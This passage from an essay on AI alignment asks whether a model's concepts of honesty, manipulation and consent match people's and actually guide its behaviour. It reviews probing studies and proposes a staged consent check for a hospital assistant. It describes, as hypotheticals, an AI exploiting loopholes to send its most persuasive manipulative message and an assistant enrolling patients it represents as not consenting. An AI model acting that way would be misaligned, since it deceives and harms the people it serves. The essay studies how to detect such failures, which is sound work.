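4. Does the concept guide what the model does?

Probes with proper controls, together with interventions on a model's inferences, can show whether it *has* a concept such as honesty. This is the easiest thing to establish, because a model without the concept would be bad at predicting human text. It is also the least reassuring, because dangerous systems would pass too. A con artist, for example, has to understand how honest people talk in order to sound honest.

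To check whether a model's boundary for a concept matches people's, researchers need to compare how people and the model classify the same borderline cases. Similarity judgments can't establish this, as the example of two boundaries for LIE showed. Researchers also need to know how often people agree with one another about these cases.

A model's uncertainty can also help show whether its concepts match ours. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a map of how people organise a subject, and measures how much of the model's uncertainty the map explains. Suppose a model gives similar probabilities to "threatened" and "merely pressured" when classifying a patient who signed a form. People would put both under "did not agree freely", so the model's uncertainty fits the human map. If it gives similar probabilities to "threatened" and "pleased to help",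 it may lack the important distinction between agreeing freely and not.

*Unfamiliar cases* have to differ from the training data in substance as well as wording. If the training data includes a story about a forged cheque, changing the names doesn't make it an unfamiliar case. To test whether the concept *guides* the model, researchers have to watch what the model does when violating the concept would help it finish a task. They then have to alter the model's internal representation of the concept and see whether its behaviour changes.

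### When human examples run out

Chess is a good place to study unfamiliar cases because human experts have names for their concepts and computers play better than they do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level. They trained probes to detect six human concepts in its activations, including the knight outpost, a square where a knight is well supported and hard to drive away. In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would presumably get about 50%.

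The researchers also used 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72% with the best method, but for control of the centre it fell only from 77% to 73%. The researchers describe the drop as 10% to 20%, but the falls in their table range from 1 to 12 percentage points and average just under 8.

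Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations a system uses to win games diverge from human thinking. If that is right, a researcher checking value concepts who looked only at the early layers would find the human concept and might approve a system whose decisions depended on something else. The risk is greatest for systems that developers train to get results, because such systems can find strategies that no person has tried or judged.

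But the evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The study compares layers of a single network, so it doesn't show that networks become less human-like as they get better at chess. The last layers of a network prepare its output, and the network may already have used the concept of an outpost by layer 15. Erasing the concept at layer 5 and checking whether the network plays worse would help test this. Probing the same network at several points in its training would show whether the human concepts fade as it improves. The network also plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so the drop there may be due to poor play rather than non-human concepts.

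### From having a concept to acting on it

Training a model on one kind of behaviour can change its behaviour elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment. So before training a model to be more loyal, for example, a developer would want to know what else will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), using 66 values from the constitution Anthropic published for its models. They trained separate copies of four open base models, each copy on a single value, then gave the copies dilemmas in which two values conflict.

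The score is the change in how often a model sides with a value, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60% of the dilemmas that involve it. If training on loyalty raises this to 70%, the score is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25. If training lowers it to 45%, the score is (0.45 − 0.60)/0.60 = −0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values did much better, with a correlation of up to 0.45, though the maximum possible for this kind of method was about 0.89. A list of a model's intended values is therefore little help in predicting how training on one will affect the others, but examining its activations helps somewhat.

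This is some evidence that the representations are connected with behaviour, but it doesn't test whether they match people's. Another language model scored the behaviour, and the comparison included no human judgments of how the values are related. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained models arranged the 66 values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. *The Grounding Gap* found that its models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so agreement among models may not mean that they match people.

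### Extending concepts as people would

People haven't yet decided about some unfamiliar cases. In an essay on "human-like philosophy", Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems will constantly have to apply our concepts to such cases. Philosophers often do this by seeking what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, there may be no objectively correct answer to whether our moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs, but we might still want an AI to work out its answer the way we would, because that way of reasoning is ours.

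Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI being capable of extending concepts as people would and being disposed to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable more or less by default, so he worries mainly about disposition. His distinction is close to the one between having a concept and being guided by it. A system could predict exactly what we would say about a new case after careful thought, but still decide the case by some other method.

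His main example is MANIPULATION. Advanced systems will probably find ways of influencing people that nobody has thought of, including some that people couldn't understand. People haven't written any judgments of these methods, but somebody or something will have to decide whether they are acceptable. If an AI gets this wrong, people may not be able to correct it, because the AI may already have influenced what they think.

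Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's concepts have to match ours exactly. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest when it matters, and so could an AI with a slightly inhuman concept, which he calls "schmonesty". How close the match has to be depends on how hard the system searches for exceptions. Suppose an AI fails to recognise one in 1,000 manipulative messages as manipulative. If it writes one such message, it will almost certainly reject it. But if it writes 10,000, about ten will pass, and it can send the most persuasive of those. Carlsmith therefore thinks a system is safer if it treats honesty as a limit on what it does rather than as something to maximise, though he grants that it might still find loopholes near the limit.

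### Whose concepts set the standard?

Carlsmith notes that asking whose version of philosophy an AI should follow is much like asking whose values it should have. He leaves both questions open, but a developer who runs a check has to choose whose judgments to use. Wynn and colleagues, for example, collected their ratings from English speakers in the United States, so a model that matches those ratings may not match other people's.

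A model may sometimes fail to match a human concept because people don't share one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identified 65 concepts that written instructions seemed unable to convey fully to the models it tested. Earlier research had measured human agreement on 37 of them. People agreed moderately or well on 76% of those 37 and poorly on the rest. Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain the models' failure on most of the 37, but for about a quarter of them, there may be no shared human concept to match.

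Even a concept that nearly everyone shares may be the wrong standard. In a society that thinks it fair to underpay women, an AI that perfectly matched the shared concept FAIR would help employers underpay them. A developer who aimed for the *ideal* concept instead would have to defend a view about what fairness requires. For most uses, a reasonable compromise is to start from the shared concept of the people the system will affect, report how much they disagree with each other, and state openly where the system should depart from their concept.

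### A staged check for CONSENT

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to ask patients whether researchers may use their medical records. The assistant needs a good concept of consent, because it could treat patients badly even if everything it told them before they signed the form was true.

The hospital would begin by **setting the standard**. It could write 600 short cases, have 30 patients per case judge whether the person in it consented, and ask some of them again a month later. Some cases would be clear, and others would involve a patient who was sedated, misunderstood the form or feared annoying her doctor. Doctors and lawyers would judge the same cases separately. This stage fails if the groups disagree about what counts as consent, or if many patients change their answers. The hospital would then have to choose and defend a standard before going any further, though the failure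 wouldn't reflect a fault in the model.

Next, researchers would test whether the model has the concept of consent. They would write pairs of stories in which a patient says yes, but in one story a nurse has hinted that the patient's treatment depends on saying yes. They would train a probe on these stories and test it on others about borrowing a car or sharing a photograph. They would also erase the direction the probe found and check whether the model still predicts that a pressured patient has grounds for complaint. The model fails if the probe works only on the hospital stories, if the probe mostly detects the word "yes", or if erasing the direction doesn't change the model's predictions.

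They would check the **boundary** by comparing the model's judgments with the patients'. On cases where at least 90% of patients agree, the model fails if it departs from the majority more often than a typical patient does. It also fails if its errors mostly go one way, so that it tends to count frightened or confused people as consenting. A perfect score on 300 clear cases wouldn't be enough, because a model with a 1% error rate would get one about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). If the assistant approached 50,000 patients a year, that error rate would mean 500 mistakes.

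The **unfamiliar cases** should require thought. In one, a patient's own AI agent agrees on her behalf while she is asleep. In another, the assistant has worked out from her old messages which wording she finds hardest to refuse. Small groups of patients would discuss each case before judging it, so that the model's verdicts are compared with considered human judgments. The model fails if its agreement with patients falls much further than their agreement with one another, or if it is confident about cases that still divide patients after discussion.

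Finally, researchers would test whether the concept **guides the assistant's actions**. They would tell the assistant to enrol as many patients as possible, without mentioning consent, and have actors play hesitant patients. The worst result would be an assistant that enrols patients even when its activations represent them as not consenting, because it would have the concept and ignore it. The assistant would also fail if it behaved well but erasing the concept didn't change its behaviour. Its good behaviour would then depend on something else, such as waiting for a signature, and might disappear if the hospital replaced its paper forms with a spoken conversation. Researchers would have to repeat the whole check after any later training, even training unrelated to consent.
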